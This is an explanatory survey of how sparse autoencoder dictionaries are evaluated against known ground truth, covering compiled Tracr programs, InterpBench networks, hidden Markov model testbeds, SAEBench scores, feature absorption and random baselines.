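A compiled network runs its program on every input, so it has no natural negative examples. O'Neill and Bui created some by altering vectors inside the attention heads. Each head computes a query and a key, which determine where it attends, and a value, which determines what it copies. If the weights for one of these vectors were all zero, meaning that the program did not use it, they added random noise to the vector. Otherwise they set it to zero. They trained the autoencoder on ten examples and counted codes on 500.

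The score measured how well the method identified which query, key and value components contribute anything to the residual stream. The AUROC was 1.0 on all four programs, so every active component had a higher count than every inactive one.

The way O'Neill and Bui made the negative examples almost guarantees this result. An active component varies across the positive examples and is always zero in the negative ones, so most of its codes occur only in positive examples. An inactive component is always zero in the positive examples, so it can have only one code there. This difference exists whatever the latents represent. Checking whether a vector is ever non-zero in the positive examples would probably have worked as well. O'Neill and Bui call the task relatively simple because they had corrupted the activations directly. On three tasks in trained language models, where the list of correct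 heads comes from earlier manual analysis, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.95.

Finding an active component is much easier than finding a variable. In the running-fraction program, a correct answer shows which parts of the second attention layer are in use, but not that the layer computes the fraction of x's or which direction it writes to. The codes also omit the latents' activation strengths, and the method never examines the latents' directions. O'Neill and Bui generally got the best results with fewer latents than dimensions, but undoing superposition requires more latents than dimensions.

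Some methods that don't use a dictionary also get perfect scores on compiled programs. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a mask that switches off as many neurons as possible while preserving a network's output. They compiled four programs that edit strings, such as one that swaps the first and last characters, and the mask recovered exactly the neurons that each program uses. If several methods get perfect scores on such tests, the tests can't be used to rank those methods, though they can still identify a method that doesn't work.

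### Counting features in compressed programs

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, came closer to a dictionary test. They trained sparse autoencoders on compiled programs for reversing and sorting, both at full size and after compression. Their aim was to measure how many features a network represents compared with its number of dimensions. They computed each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation and combined the shares into a number of effective features:

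$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

If four latents each account for a quarter of the total activation, $F$ is 4. If one accounts for 70% and the other three for 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6, because latents with little activity count for less.

The compiled reversal network has 45 dimensions, but Bereska and colleagues found only 12 effective features in it. They found 10 in the sorting network. They interpreted the gap between dimensions and features as redundancy in how Tracr lays out its variables. Ordinary transformers trained on the same tasks had the same numbers of effective features, which supports their interpretation.

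However, the autoencoder may also have merged variables that the program keeps separate, as the sparsity penalty would encourage for `is_x` and "the token is x". Counting features cannot distinguish redundancy in the network from merging by the dictionary. The measure relies on the assumption that each latent corresponds to one real feature, and Bereska and colleagues list splitting and merging among the ways this assumption can fail. They could have used the program's variables to test the assumption on these networks, but they report only the counts.

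When Bereska and colleagues compressed the compiled networks, the number of effective features stayed about the same until the number of dimensions fell to match it. Further compression reduced both numbers together, and eventually the networks stopped working. The researchers had hoped to use compiled programs to validate their measure at different levels of superposition, but the networks never had more effective features than dimensions, so by the researchers' definition they showed no superposition.

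They suggest that the variables in such programs are active too often to share dimensions. The running-fraction example fits this explanation, since four or five of its 14 entries are non-zero at every token of "xacx" after the second attention layer. In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, superposition appeared when each feature was absent from at least 80% of inputs.

Lindner and colleagues found overlapping directions for the indices, but the two results are compatible. Bereska and colleagues studied reversal and sorting rather than the running fraction, and they added a ReLU to the compression step to filter out small interference. They also counted features by activity, so a few weak or rarely active features could overlap without raising the count above the number of dimensions.

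### Matching latents to variables

No research paper seems to have matched a dictionary's latents to the variables of a Tracr program, either in the original network or after rotation or compression, though someone may have tried it informally. The score itself already exists. It takes the known direction $u_i$ of each feature, finds the latent direction $r_j$ closest to it, and averages the cosine similarities:

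$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used this score on a small language model trained on children's stories. Only eight neurons per MLP layer are active at a time in this model. They treated the neurons' output directions as the correct answers, and a sparse autoencoder scored 0.465. For a compressed Tracr network, the correct answers would be the rows of $W$, if the network still uses the original variables.

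The score would need a baseline, because in a small space some latent will be close to any direction by chance. With 64 random directions in 8 dimensions, the closest one to a given variable would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which is higher than the 0.71 for a latent exactly between two perpendicular variables. A dictionary that had learned nothing could therefore still have a fairly high average. Comparing each latent's activation with the value of the variable would help, as would using larger programs.

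Many RASP programs are available, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes 121 that GPT-4 wrote. Programs whose variables will share dimensions are harder to find. *InterpBench* (2024), a set of transformers trained to follow known programs, left out a dictionary test because each model performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition. A better test would probably need a program with many variables that are each rarely active, such as one that combines several tasks and performs only one on each input.

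## Networks trained to follow a known program or process

Most of the weights and activations in a Tracr network are exactly zero, so a method that works on one may fail on a network with ordinary weights. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to address this with *InterpBench*, a benchmark of 86 transformers. Each was trained so that parts of the network chosen in advance compute the same intermediate results as a known program.

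### Swapping activations between inputs

The training uses interchange interventions. A researcher runs a network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and then runs the base again with one internal activation replaced by its value from the source. If that activation holds a variable of the program, swapping that variable's value in the program in the same way should give the same output.

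Suppose a program adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, by first computing $a + b$. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 5, 0, 4. Replacing the base's value of $a + b$ with the source's gives 5 + 3 = 8, while the correct sums are 6 for the base and 9 for the source. A network that adds $b$ and $c$ first also computes correct sums, but it has no activation for $a + b$ to swap.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues had already trained networks on such swaps in 2022, but their method never swaps the parts of the network that have no counterpart in the program. Gupta and colleagues found that these parts often affected the output, so they added a penalty for it. Let $P$ be the program, $N$ the network, $b$ the base and $s$ the source. $V$ is a variable of the program together with its assigned part of the network, and $U$ is a part with no counterpart. The three losses are

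$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}} = \text{error}\big(N_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\, P_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \text{error}\big(N_{U \leftarrow s}(b),\, P(b)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} = \text{error}\big(N(b),\, P(b)\big)$$

The arrow means the value comes from the source. The first loss trains the assigned parts to behave like the program's variables, the second penalises any effect that other parts have on the output, and the third is the ordinary loss for training on correct answers.

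### One training step

One of the programs, from the Tracr paper, computes the running fraction of x's. Suppose the network has two layers, each with four attention heads and an MLP. The first MLP is assigned to `is_x`, and one head in the second layer to the fraction. The other eight parts have no counterpart in the program.

Let the base be "xacx" and the source "cxaa". The correct output for the base is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the source, `is_x` is 0, 1, 0, 0, so putting these values into the program's run on the base gives 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. With invented outputs for a half-trained network, the step looks like this:

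| Loss | Part replaced | Required output | Network's output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | first MLP | 0, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.33, 0.35 | 0.0125 |
| Strictness | a head with no counterpart | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.50, 0.33, 0.40 | 0.0050 |
| Behaviour | none | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.50 | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.46 | 0.0004 |

The algorithm adjusts the weights after computing each loss, then moves on to another pair of inputs. For this program, Gupta and colleagues multiplied the strictness loss by 10, whereas the other programs needed a factor of at most 1. They trained until every swap on a validation set gave the required output, which usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

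The strictness loss can fail when training replaces only one unassigned part at a time, because two such parts could carry the same information and a later layer could ignore whichever one differs from the rest. To try to prevent this, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, gave each unassigned part an independent 50% chance of being replaced. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for the 69 networks they added later, but not for the 17 they used in their evaluation.

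### How much the networks resemble trained ones

Of the 86 networks, 85 follow Tracr programs. GPT-4 helped write 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from an existing collection. Their tasks include removing repeated tokens and classifying messages as spam by keywords. Many of the 59 only change each token separately, for instance by doubling it, and so have few intermediate variables. The last network performs indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Its program is a simplified version of the circuit that earlier researchers had proposed for GPT-2.

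For the running fraction, Gupta and colleagues compared the weight distributions of three networks with the same architecture, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence between the *InterpBench* network and a normally trained one was 0.16, compared with 6.87 between the Tracr network and the normally trained one. This comparison does not measure how the weights are arranged, since shuffling a weight matrix would not change its distribution.

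For a second comparison, based on what the weights do, Gupta and colleagues applied ACDC, a method that searches for a circuit by removing connections that hardly affect the output. They then replaced every part that ACDC had rejected with its average activation and measured the remaining accuracy at different settings. Across five programs, the accuracies for normally trained networks had a correlation of 0.80 with those for *InterpBench* networks and 0.57 with those for Tracr networks. In both comparisons, "normally trained" means a small network trained on the same task, not a language model.

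### Scores for finding circuits

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods for finding the connections that a network uses, and scored them by AUROC against the connections in the program. ACDC did significantly better than three of the others, including one that learns a mask for each component ($p \approx 0.0004$). Earlier tests on circuits that people had worked out by hand had not separated ACDC from that method. The remaining method, based on averaged gradients, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

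The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. They noticed very small gradients, possibly because they had trained until every swap was correct, and two of the weaker methods rely on gradients. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the tasks and reported that some did not work as intended and others required only memorisation. They considered five of the public networks the most robust, including the one for the running fraction.

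### Dictionaries on these networks

The single-task networks of *InterpBench* have too few features for a good dictionary test, so Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained networks on several tasks at once, with a token at the start of each input indicating the task. The tasks' circuits share an MLP, which should encourage neurons to respond to unrelated things. They planned to train sparse autoencoders on these networks but ran out of time, and neither set of networks seems to have published dictionary scores.

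*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) included a network trained with the *InterpBench* method to perform indirect object identification, and used its known connections to score circuit-finding methods. It tested dictionaries separately, on normally trained language models, and measured whether the features a method finds match a variable that matters for a task. Sparse autoencoder latents did no better than individual neurons, while a method trained with labels did best. In a normally trained model, such a variable is a hypothesis about how the model performs the task. The success of the method trained with labels suggests that the hypotheses were at least partly right, much as accurate linear probes did for Othello squares.

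### Variables that the program does not list

An *InterpBench* network may represent variables that are not in the program, because the training losses constrain only the network's output. This would make it harder to score a dictionary on such a network than on one of Tracr's uncompressed networks, which don't have this problem.

The first MLP in the running-fraction network could write both `is_x` and "the token is c". A swap replaces the MLP's whole output, so both variables would change together, and all three losses could still be zero if later layers ignored the second one. The unassigned heads start with random weights, so they also pass on some information about the input, which the strictness loss removes only if it affects the output. The residual stream also contains the token and its position from the start. A dictionary with latents for any of these properties would correctly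 describe the activations.

Gupta and colleagues' checks suggest that such extra variables exist. The output rarely changed when they replaced the activation of a single unassigned part with its average. But when they did this to all the unassigned parts at once in the running-fraction network, no output stayed within 0.05 of the correct value. About 84% were within 0.25, a wide margin for a fraction between 0 and 1. Accuracy for the classification programs ranged from 63% to 100%.

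Replacing a constant contribution with its average changes nothing, so some of the unassigned parts must vary with the input, or at least with the position. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many parts at once can push the activations outside their usual range, which would exaggerate the effect, but this could not happen if the parts were all constant.

Replacing single parts with zeros also had large effects. In a network that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, zeroing changed the output in at least 75% of cases for half of the unassigned parts. This is weaker evidence for extra variables, since removing a constant that later layers rely on would have the same effect.

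Like the list of Othello squares, the program can therefore be used to find what a dictionary has missed more reliably than to identify false latents. If the network passes all the swap tests, the first MLP's output must carry the information in `is_x`, and a dictionary that loses it has failed. The losses also don't determine the direction of `is_x`, so researchers would have to estimate it before comparing directions. In a footnote, Anders and Garriga-Alonso asked whether a mismatch between the latents and the program would be the autoencoder's fault or would mean that training had failed to produce the intended circuit.

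Swapping one latent's contribution at a time could help show how that latent relates to the program. If the output changes as it would after swapping `is_x` in the program, the latent carries that variable. If swapping an unlisted latent changes the output in some other way, the network departs from the program. If the swap has no effect, the network may represent the property without using it. Gupta and colleagues suggest training networks with variables assigned to chosen subspaces rather than whole heads or MLPs, which would make the directions easier to compare. The rest of the space would need its own strictness loss.

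Constraining the architecture avoids part of this problem. In the children's-story model of Korznikov and colleagues, each MLP's output is exactly the sum of the contributions of its few active neurons, so those neurons account for all of it. The autoencoder scored 0.465 on this model, compared with about 0.24 for the same number of random directions and 0.709 for a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input. It is uncertain whether each neuron stands for one feature. When another model described neurons and then used its descriptions to identify which texts activated them, it was correct in 86.6% of cases, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense network that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing.

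### Known data, unknown mechanism

Other testbeds control only the process that generates the data. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) uses hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a visible symbol at each step. These models have four states and six symbols, and a process in the first state stays there with probability 0.7. The three versions have the same transition probabilities but differ in how easily the hidden state can be inferred from the symbols. The first state's most common symbol has a probability of 0.78 in the easy version, 0.45 in the medium one and 0.24 in the hard one.

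He trained five small transformers on each version until they predicted the next symbol almost as well as an exact calculation could. He then sorted the activations after the second layer into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state using labels, and counted how often the network moved from one cluster to another on new sequences. The score compares these frequencies $\hat{T}$ with the true transition probabilities $T$:

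$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} D_{\text{KL}}\big(T_i \,\|\, \hat{T}_i\big)$$

where $T_i$ is the list of probabilities for leaving or staying in state $i$. Lower values are better:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of the trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Sparse autoencoder on the trained network | 0.117 | 0.258 | 0.416 |
| Activations of an untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
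| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

The autoencoder did not improve the score in any version. This is weak evidence against dictionaries, since he tried only one setting, with 128 latents and two passes over about 19,000 activations. The score also measures how well four clusters reproduce the transitions, not whether any latent matches a hidden state.

The process that generates the data is known exactly, but it does not determine how the network's weights make predictions. The network also cannot represent the hidden state reliably, because the symbols don't reveal it. Even an exact calculation from the earlier symbols picks the right state only 56% of the time in the easy version and 38% in the hard one. A latent for "the process is in state 2" would therefore make many errors in any dictionary.

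The probability of each state given the symbols so far is a better target. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* that a linear map could recover these probabilities from transformers trained on such processes. Abdullah X also recovered them from trained networks, but about as accurately from untrained ones. Othello is a clearer case, because networks with random weights gave very poor reconstructions of the board.

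He did find evidence that the trained networks use the clusters. In the easy version, replacing an activation with one from a different cluster changed the predictions 27 times as much as replacing it with one from the same cluster. In the hard version the ratio was only about 3, and both effects were tiny.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) tested a dictionary against the probabilities themselves. He combined five independent hidden processes so that every token carried information about all of them, then trained a transformer on the combined output. His method groups latents whose directions lie close to a shared subspace and looks for a set of probabilities within each group. It recovered all five processes without labels, with an average $R^2$ of 0.61. Like board reconstruction, this score evaluates groups of latents, so it does not require one latent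 per variable.

Knowing the program or process a network was trained to follow also doesn't establish whether the network uses a latent that matches it. Menon and Krueger (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained autoencoders on networks that had learned artificial languages, including strings of correctly nested brackets. Some latents correlated with features of the input but had no causal effect on the network's computation, and a score based only on the grammar would count them as successes.

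## What these tests leave unmeasured for natural language

Researchers can score a dictionary against a list of properties for board games, compiled programs and artificial processes, but they have no such list for natural language. Natural language differs from these testbeds in several other ways that affect how far the results apply to it.

### What makes language harder to score

The Othello list has 128 properties and the chess list has 768, and each covers every piece on the board. Nobody can write a complete list for the sentence "The bank raised its rates again". A model might represent the topic of finance, the past tense, the fact that this has happened before and the style of a newspaper, among many other things. SAEBench, a suite of eight scores for language-model dictionaries, uses labelled concepts such as professions, languages and sentiment. Karvonen and colleagues, who built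 it, acknowledge that these concepts let them examine only a fraction of each dictionary's latents. A later addition uses 113 labelled datasets, but even if each matched a different latent, they would cover less than 0.2% of a dictionary with 65,536 latents.

Language also lacks an agreed state at each token, whereas exactly one position is correct after a complete chess move. In the sentence "The old man the boats", a reader who has reached "man" will take it for a noun, but the rest of the sentence shows that it is a verb. If a latent for nouns fires on "man", whether that is an error depends on whether the labels are based on the whole sentence or only the text so far. Probabilities would be a fairer target, as they were for hidden Markov models, but nobody can calculate the true ones for English.

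Concepts in natural language also vary far more in frequency than board-game properties do. A typical property on the Othello list holds in about 27% of positions, whereas Arabic script made up 0.13% of the text that Bricken and colleagues used, and many concepts are much rarer. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEBench dictionaries on 500 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens would appear 500 times in that data, while one that occurs in 27% of tokens would appear 135 million times. Chess is somewhat closer to language because it has rare events such as en passant.

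Finally, code cannot label most meanings. Karvonen's example is the word "lead", which can name a metal or be a verb. A text search finds every occurrence but can't tell the two apart, so people or another model must do the labelling, and their mistakes affect the score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 occurrences refer to the metal, and the labeller labels 95% of each group correctly. The labeller then marks 95 true cases and 45 false ones as the metal. Measured against these labels, a perfect latent for the metal would have a precision of 95/100 and a recall of 95/140, giving an F1 score of 0.79.

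### Nested concepts and feature absorption

Many concepts in language are nested; for example, every pig is a mammal, and the token "snake" starts with S. With nested concepts, sparsity encourages feature absorption, a fault in which the latent for the broader concept stops firing wherever a narrower concept applies.

As an invented example, let a network represent "starts with S" along (1, 0) and "is the token *snake*" along (0, 1), each at strength 1. For "snake", the activation is (1, 1), and for any other token that starts with S it is (1, 0). One dictionary has a latent along each of these directions. In the other, the "snake" latent points along (0.71, 0.71), and the two latents are

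$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_S - x_{\text{snake}}), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\,x_{\text{snake}}\big)$$

where $x_S$ and $x_{\text{snake}}$ are the two entries of the activation. The first latent is silent on "snake", because the second one now supplies the information about the letter as well. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the penalty favours the second:

| Token | Number of tokens | Sum of activations, separate latents | Sum of activations, with absorption |
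|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | 5 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Other tokens starting with S | 95 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.05 | 1.02 |

This resembles the earlier example of two Othello squares that share a latent for "A and B". Representing those squares with combination latents required a third latent, because either square could be "mine" without the other. Absorption needs no extra latent, because "snake" always starts with "s".

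The "starts with S" latent in this example has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 score of 0.97, so its failures would barely lower an average over many concepts. But a researcher who sees that the latent doesn't fire on "snake" might wrongly conclude that the network ignores the word's first letter. Karvonen and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which a latent for S fires on 95% of the tokens that start with S and misses an arbitrary 5%.

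SAEBench measures absorption with first letters, which are among the few properties of text that code can label exactly. The test looks for tokens on which the main latents for a letter fail and other latents compensate. Absorption got worse as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE contains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, and each must reconstruct the activations without the latents outside it. This helps keep general concepts intact in the smallest dictionary. Allowing more active latents also reduced absorption.

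A flat list of board squares is a poor test for this problem. No property on the Othello list implies another, so one listed property cannot absorb another. An unlisted pattern could still absorb a listed property. Huben found a latent that fires when the five squares from F2 to F6 are all white. If the latent for "F2 is white" did not fire in those cases, its recall would fall and so would coverage, but many other faults also lower recall. Board reconstruction would not fall, because the latent for the whole run predicts "F2 is white" with high precision and would supply the missing information.

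Researchers could test for absorption in chess by adding nested properties that code can label, such as "my piece is on f3" and "my knight is on f3". They would first have to show that the network represents the broader property as a feature, because otherwise a missing latent would not be a failure of the dictionary. The check latents in ChessGPT are good candidates because several activate only for particular attackers. A general check latent that did not activate during knight checks would be a case of absorption.

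SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso introduced in 2026, builds artificial activations by combining 16,384 known feature directions. Some features are far more common than others, and 10,880 of the features belong to 128 trees in which each feature can be active only if its parent is. This reproduces the nesting and uneven frequencies of language. But no network computes with these activations, so researchers can't use them to test whether a latent affects a computation.

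### Rankings on board games and on language

Testbeds would still be useful for choosing a training method if the methods that win on board games also win on language. Standard, gated and p-annealed dictionaries appear both in the 2024 board-game study by Karvonen and colleagues and in SAEBench, so it is possible to compare them. The SAEBench results below are for Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google:

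| Comparison | Board games | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| p-annealed and standard | p-annealed better on coverage and loss recovered | p-annealed better on loss recovered, absorption and three other scores |
| p-annealed and gated | roughly equal on old and new scores | gated better on loss recovered, p-annealed better on absorption |
| TopK and the others | not in the 2024 study | second only to BatchTopK on loss recovered at an L0 below 100 |
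| Large and small dictionaries | large ones better on coverage and board reconstruction | large ones better on loss recovered but mostly worse on absorption |

The advantage of p-annealing over the standard penalty largely carries over from board games to language models. It roughly matches gating on board games, but on Gemma, which of the two does better depends on the score used. Little can be concluded about TopK, because the study that trained it on Othello, by Cao and colleagues, trained some of its eight dictionary types differently from others.

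The difference in the last row is partly due to the scores, since extra latents can't lower coverage and neither board-game score is designed to detect absorption. A researcher who used only the board games would see the benefits of a larger dictionary but miss absorption, which is one of its drawbacks.

The SAEBench test most similar to coverage is sparse probing with a single latent. For each labelled concept, the test picks the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then measures how well a classifier based on that latent detects the concept. At 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, the standard dictionaries scored best, which contradicts the board-game results. The contradiction may not be real, because the scores are close together. Chanin repeated the test five times on one dictionary with different random seeds and calculated that the scores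 from two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable.

The experiments also differ in scale and sparsity. Gemma-2-2B has roughly a hundred times as many parameters as OthelloGPT, and its residual stream has 2,304 dimensions instead of 512. The board-game dictionaries had 8 or 16 latents per dimension, and the SAEBench dictionaries had between 2 and 28. A given L0 is also a larger share of the dimensions in OthelloGPT than in Gemma. The Othello comparison by Cao and colleagues used an L0 of about 219, or 43% of the number of dimensions, while an L0 of 100 on Gemma is only 4%.

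Rankings can also change between language models. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka dictionaries had a clear advantage in spurious correlation removal on Gemma, but not on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. This test trains a classifier on biased data, for instance where profession and gender are correlated, then deletes the latents for gender and checks whether the classifier's bias goes away. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents such concepts only weakly. If so, the score partly measures the model rather than the dictionary, as it may for forks in ChessGPT.

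The language rankings are uncertain. Matryoshka dictionaries came out best on five of the eight SAEBench scores, but those five include the two that Chanin advises against. One is spurious correlation removal. When Chanin tested it on artificial activations, 11 of 35 trained dictionaries scored higher than a dictionary that contained the true directions and computed the true activations. He also measured the rank correlation between pairs of SAEBench scores, which averaged 0.44 across dictionaries of very different types and 0.08 across four similar ones. Because the scores disagree, no ranking from board games could match all of them.

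*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) also provides direct evidence that a change of data can reverse a ranking, although it compares ways of preparing activations rather than different autoencoders. Xiao and Wilson built vectors by adding two of 16 known directions in eight dimensions. They trained autoencoders on two versions of the vectors, one before and one after a step that stretches some directions up to 100 times as much as others. Both versions contain the same information. When they generated the directions before the stretching, training on the unstretched version gave a recovery score of 0.84, compared with 0.50 for the stretched one. When they generated the directions after the stretching, the stretched version scored 0.84 and the unstretched version 0.48.

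### Supervised dictionaries for one task

Even if nobody can list every property of language, researchers can try to list those that matter for one narrow task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) does this for indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to".

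They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that is the right answer, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. Earlier researchers had found that the model's attention heads use these attributes. For every value of each attribute, Makelov and colleagues computed a direction by averaging activations. For the answer "Mary", it is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{the answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

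where $a$ is the activation of one part of the network and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over sentences. The supervised dictionary approximates an activation by the overall average plus one direction for each of the three attributes.

Suppose the overall average is (2, 1), the average for "Mary" is (3, 1) and the average for "John" is (1, 1). The directions are then (1, 0) for Mary and (−1, 0) for John. To change the answer in the activation (3.2, 1.5) from Mary to John, a researcher subtracts the Mary direction and adds the John direction, which gives (1.2, 1.5). If the network then predicts "John", the directions capture something it uses.

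Makelov and colleagues tested the supervised dictionary in three ways and then put sparse autoencoders through the same tests. They checked whether the network could still do the task with the reconstructed activations and whether it failed without them. They checked whether changing a few features could edit one attribute at a time. And they checked whether the features that seemed to describe an attribute also had the corresponding effect. The first test uses the score

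$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{average logit difference with reconstructed activations}}{\text{average logit difference of the untouched network}}$$

The logit difference is the log-probability of the right name minus that of the repeated name. It averages about 3.3 in the untouched network, which corresponds to odds of about 27 to 1 for the right name over the repeated one. If the reconstruction lowered it to 3.0, the score would be 0.91.

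The sparse autoencoders had interpretable latents for the task, and some of the newer types, such as gated and TopK, allowed edits about as effective as those made with the supervised dictionary. This is more encouraging than the result of Mueller and colleagues, who found latents no better than individual neurons at matching the variables of a task. But the autoencoders that allowed comparable edits were trained only on sentences of this one form, so they didn't have to divide their latents among all the other things that text can be about. Makelov and colleagues also saw autoencoders split what seemed to be a single concept over many latents, and favour features with large magnitudes.

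Makelov and colleagues object that the concepts used in the board-game scores, such as pieces on squares, are meaningful to people but may not match what the network computes. Their own tests give a dictionary credit for allowing control over the network, even if its latents differ from the supervised directions. The method also offers some protection against a badly chosen attribute, because if the activations contain no linear information about it, its directions shrink towards zero as the number of sentences grows. But an attribute that merely correlates with what the network uses would still get a direction, so the edits are necessary. Makelov and colleagues call the choice of attributes crucial, and they tried alternatives that did no better.

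The main drawback is the work each new task requires. SAGE, a 2024 framework from Venhoff and colleagues, extends the approach to larger models by automatically finding the activations that matter for a task. Someone still has to choose the task and its attributes, so the result is several short lists of attributes rather than one general list.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues that, since nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, better performance on practical tasks would be alternative evidence for dictionaries. According to Chanin's summary, the paper's latent-based classifiers did worse than logistic regression when data were scarce, when labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data. This is evidence against using dictionaries for classification, but weaker evidence about whether the latents are correct.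 Linear probes also beat every dictionary at reading Othello boards, even dictionaries that preserved most of the board.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

In Othello, dictionaries for a network with random weights preserved almost nothing of the board. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same control to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but found that the latents for random and trained networks were similarly interpretable. Other measures of dictionary quality were also broadly similar. A later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, reports this for many settings across a wide range of model sizes and several ways of randomising the weights.

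The scores in the two domains measure different things. Heap and colleagues relied on automated interpretation, in which a language model describes a latent from examples and then predicts from the description where the latent fires. A latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe, and even a random network preserves which word it has read. But the state of an Othello square depends on a long series of flips that a random network does not compute. In chess, the random network did badly on pieces but fairly well on castling rights, which leave a distinctive trace in the text.

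In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant summarised replies from Karvonen, Samuel Marks and other researchers, who accepted the results but thought the automated interpretation method partly explained them. The participant was not surprised that autoencoders might learn features of the data rather than of the model.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised the dictionary instead. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions:

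- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at random values and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine when latents fire, and only the decoder learns.

For BatchTopK dictionaries on the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, the results were:

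| | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing columns show accuracy, where chance is 0.50. Causal editing tests whether transferring latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" makes the model output that Paris is in Japan while still outputting that Parisians speak French. The soft-frozen dictionary also scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are "insufficient to certify" that a dictionary has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the evaluations, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

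The scores separate trained from restricted dictionaries to some extent. No single baseline matched the trained dictionary in every column, and the headline comparison uses the best baseline for each score. Across all tests with three random seeds, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing.

The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. Probing and automated interpretation depend on when latents fire, which the two decoder baselines are free to learn. Firing is random only in the frozen-encoder baseline, where just 30% or so of latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation. Even the directions in the soft-frozen decoder can change considerably. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within reach of any latent. But a latent can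 keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a chosen feature, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers that maximum to about 0.31. Even then, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, which supports the team's suspicion that the test is too easy.

Another weakness of the editing score is that an edit with no effect would score about 0.5, because the score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. On a later layer of Gemma and on the larger model Llama-3-8B, the fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a baseline could match them there while doing barely better than an edit with no effect.

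No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared. Chanin describes his audit as complementary to the study, but some of his results qualify it. For dictionaries trained on SynthSAEBench, single-latent probing accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the latents' directions matched the true ones. The score can therefore help rank trained dictionaries even if a partly random one also scores well. It is less helpful when accuracy is close to 100%. With 16 latents per probe, nearly every trained dictionary was more than 99% accurate on single features, although the average similarity of their directions to the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

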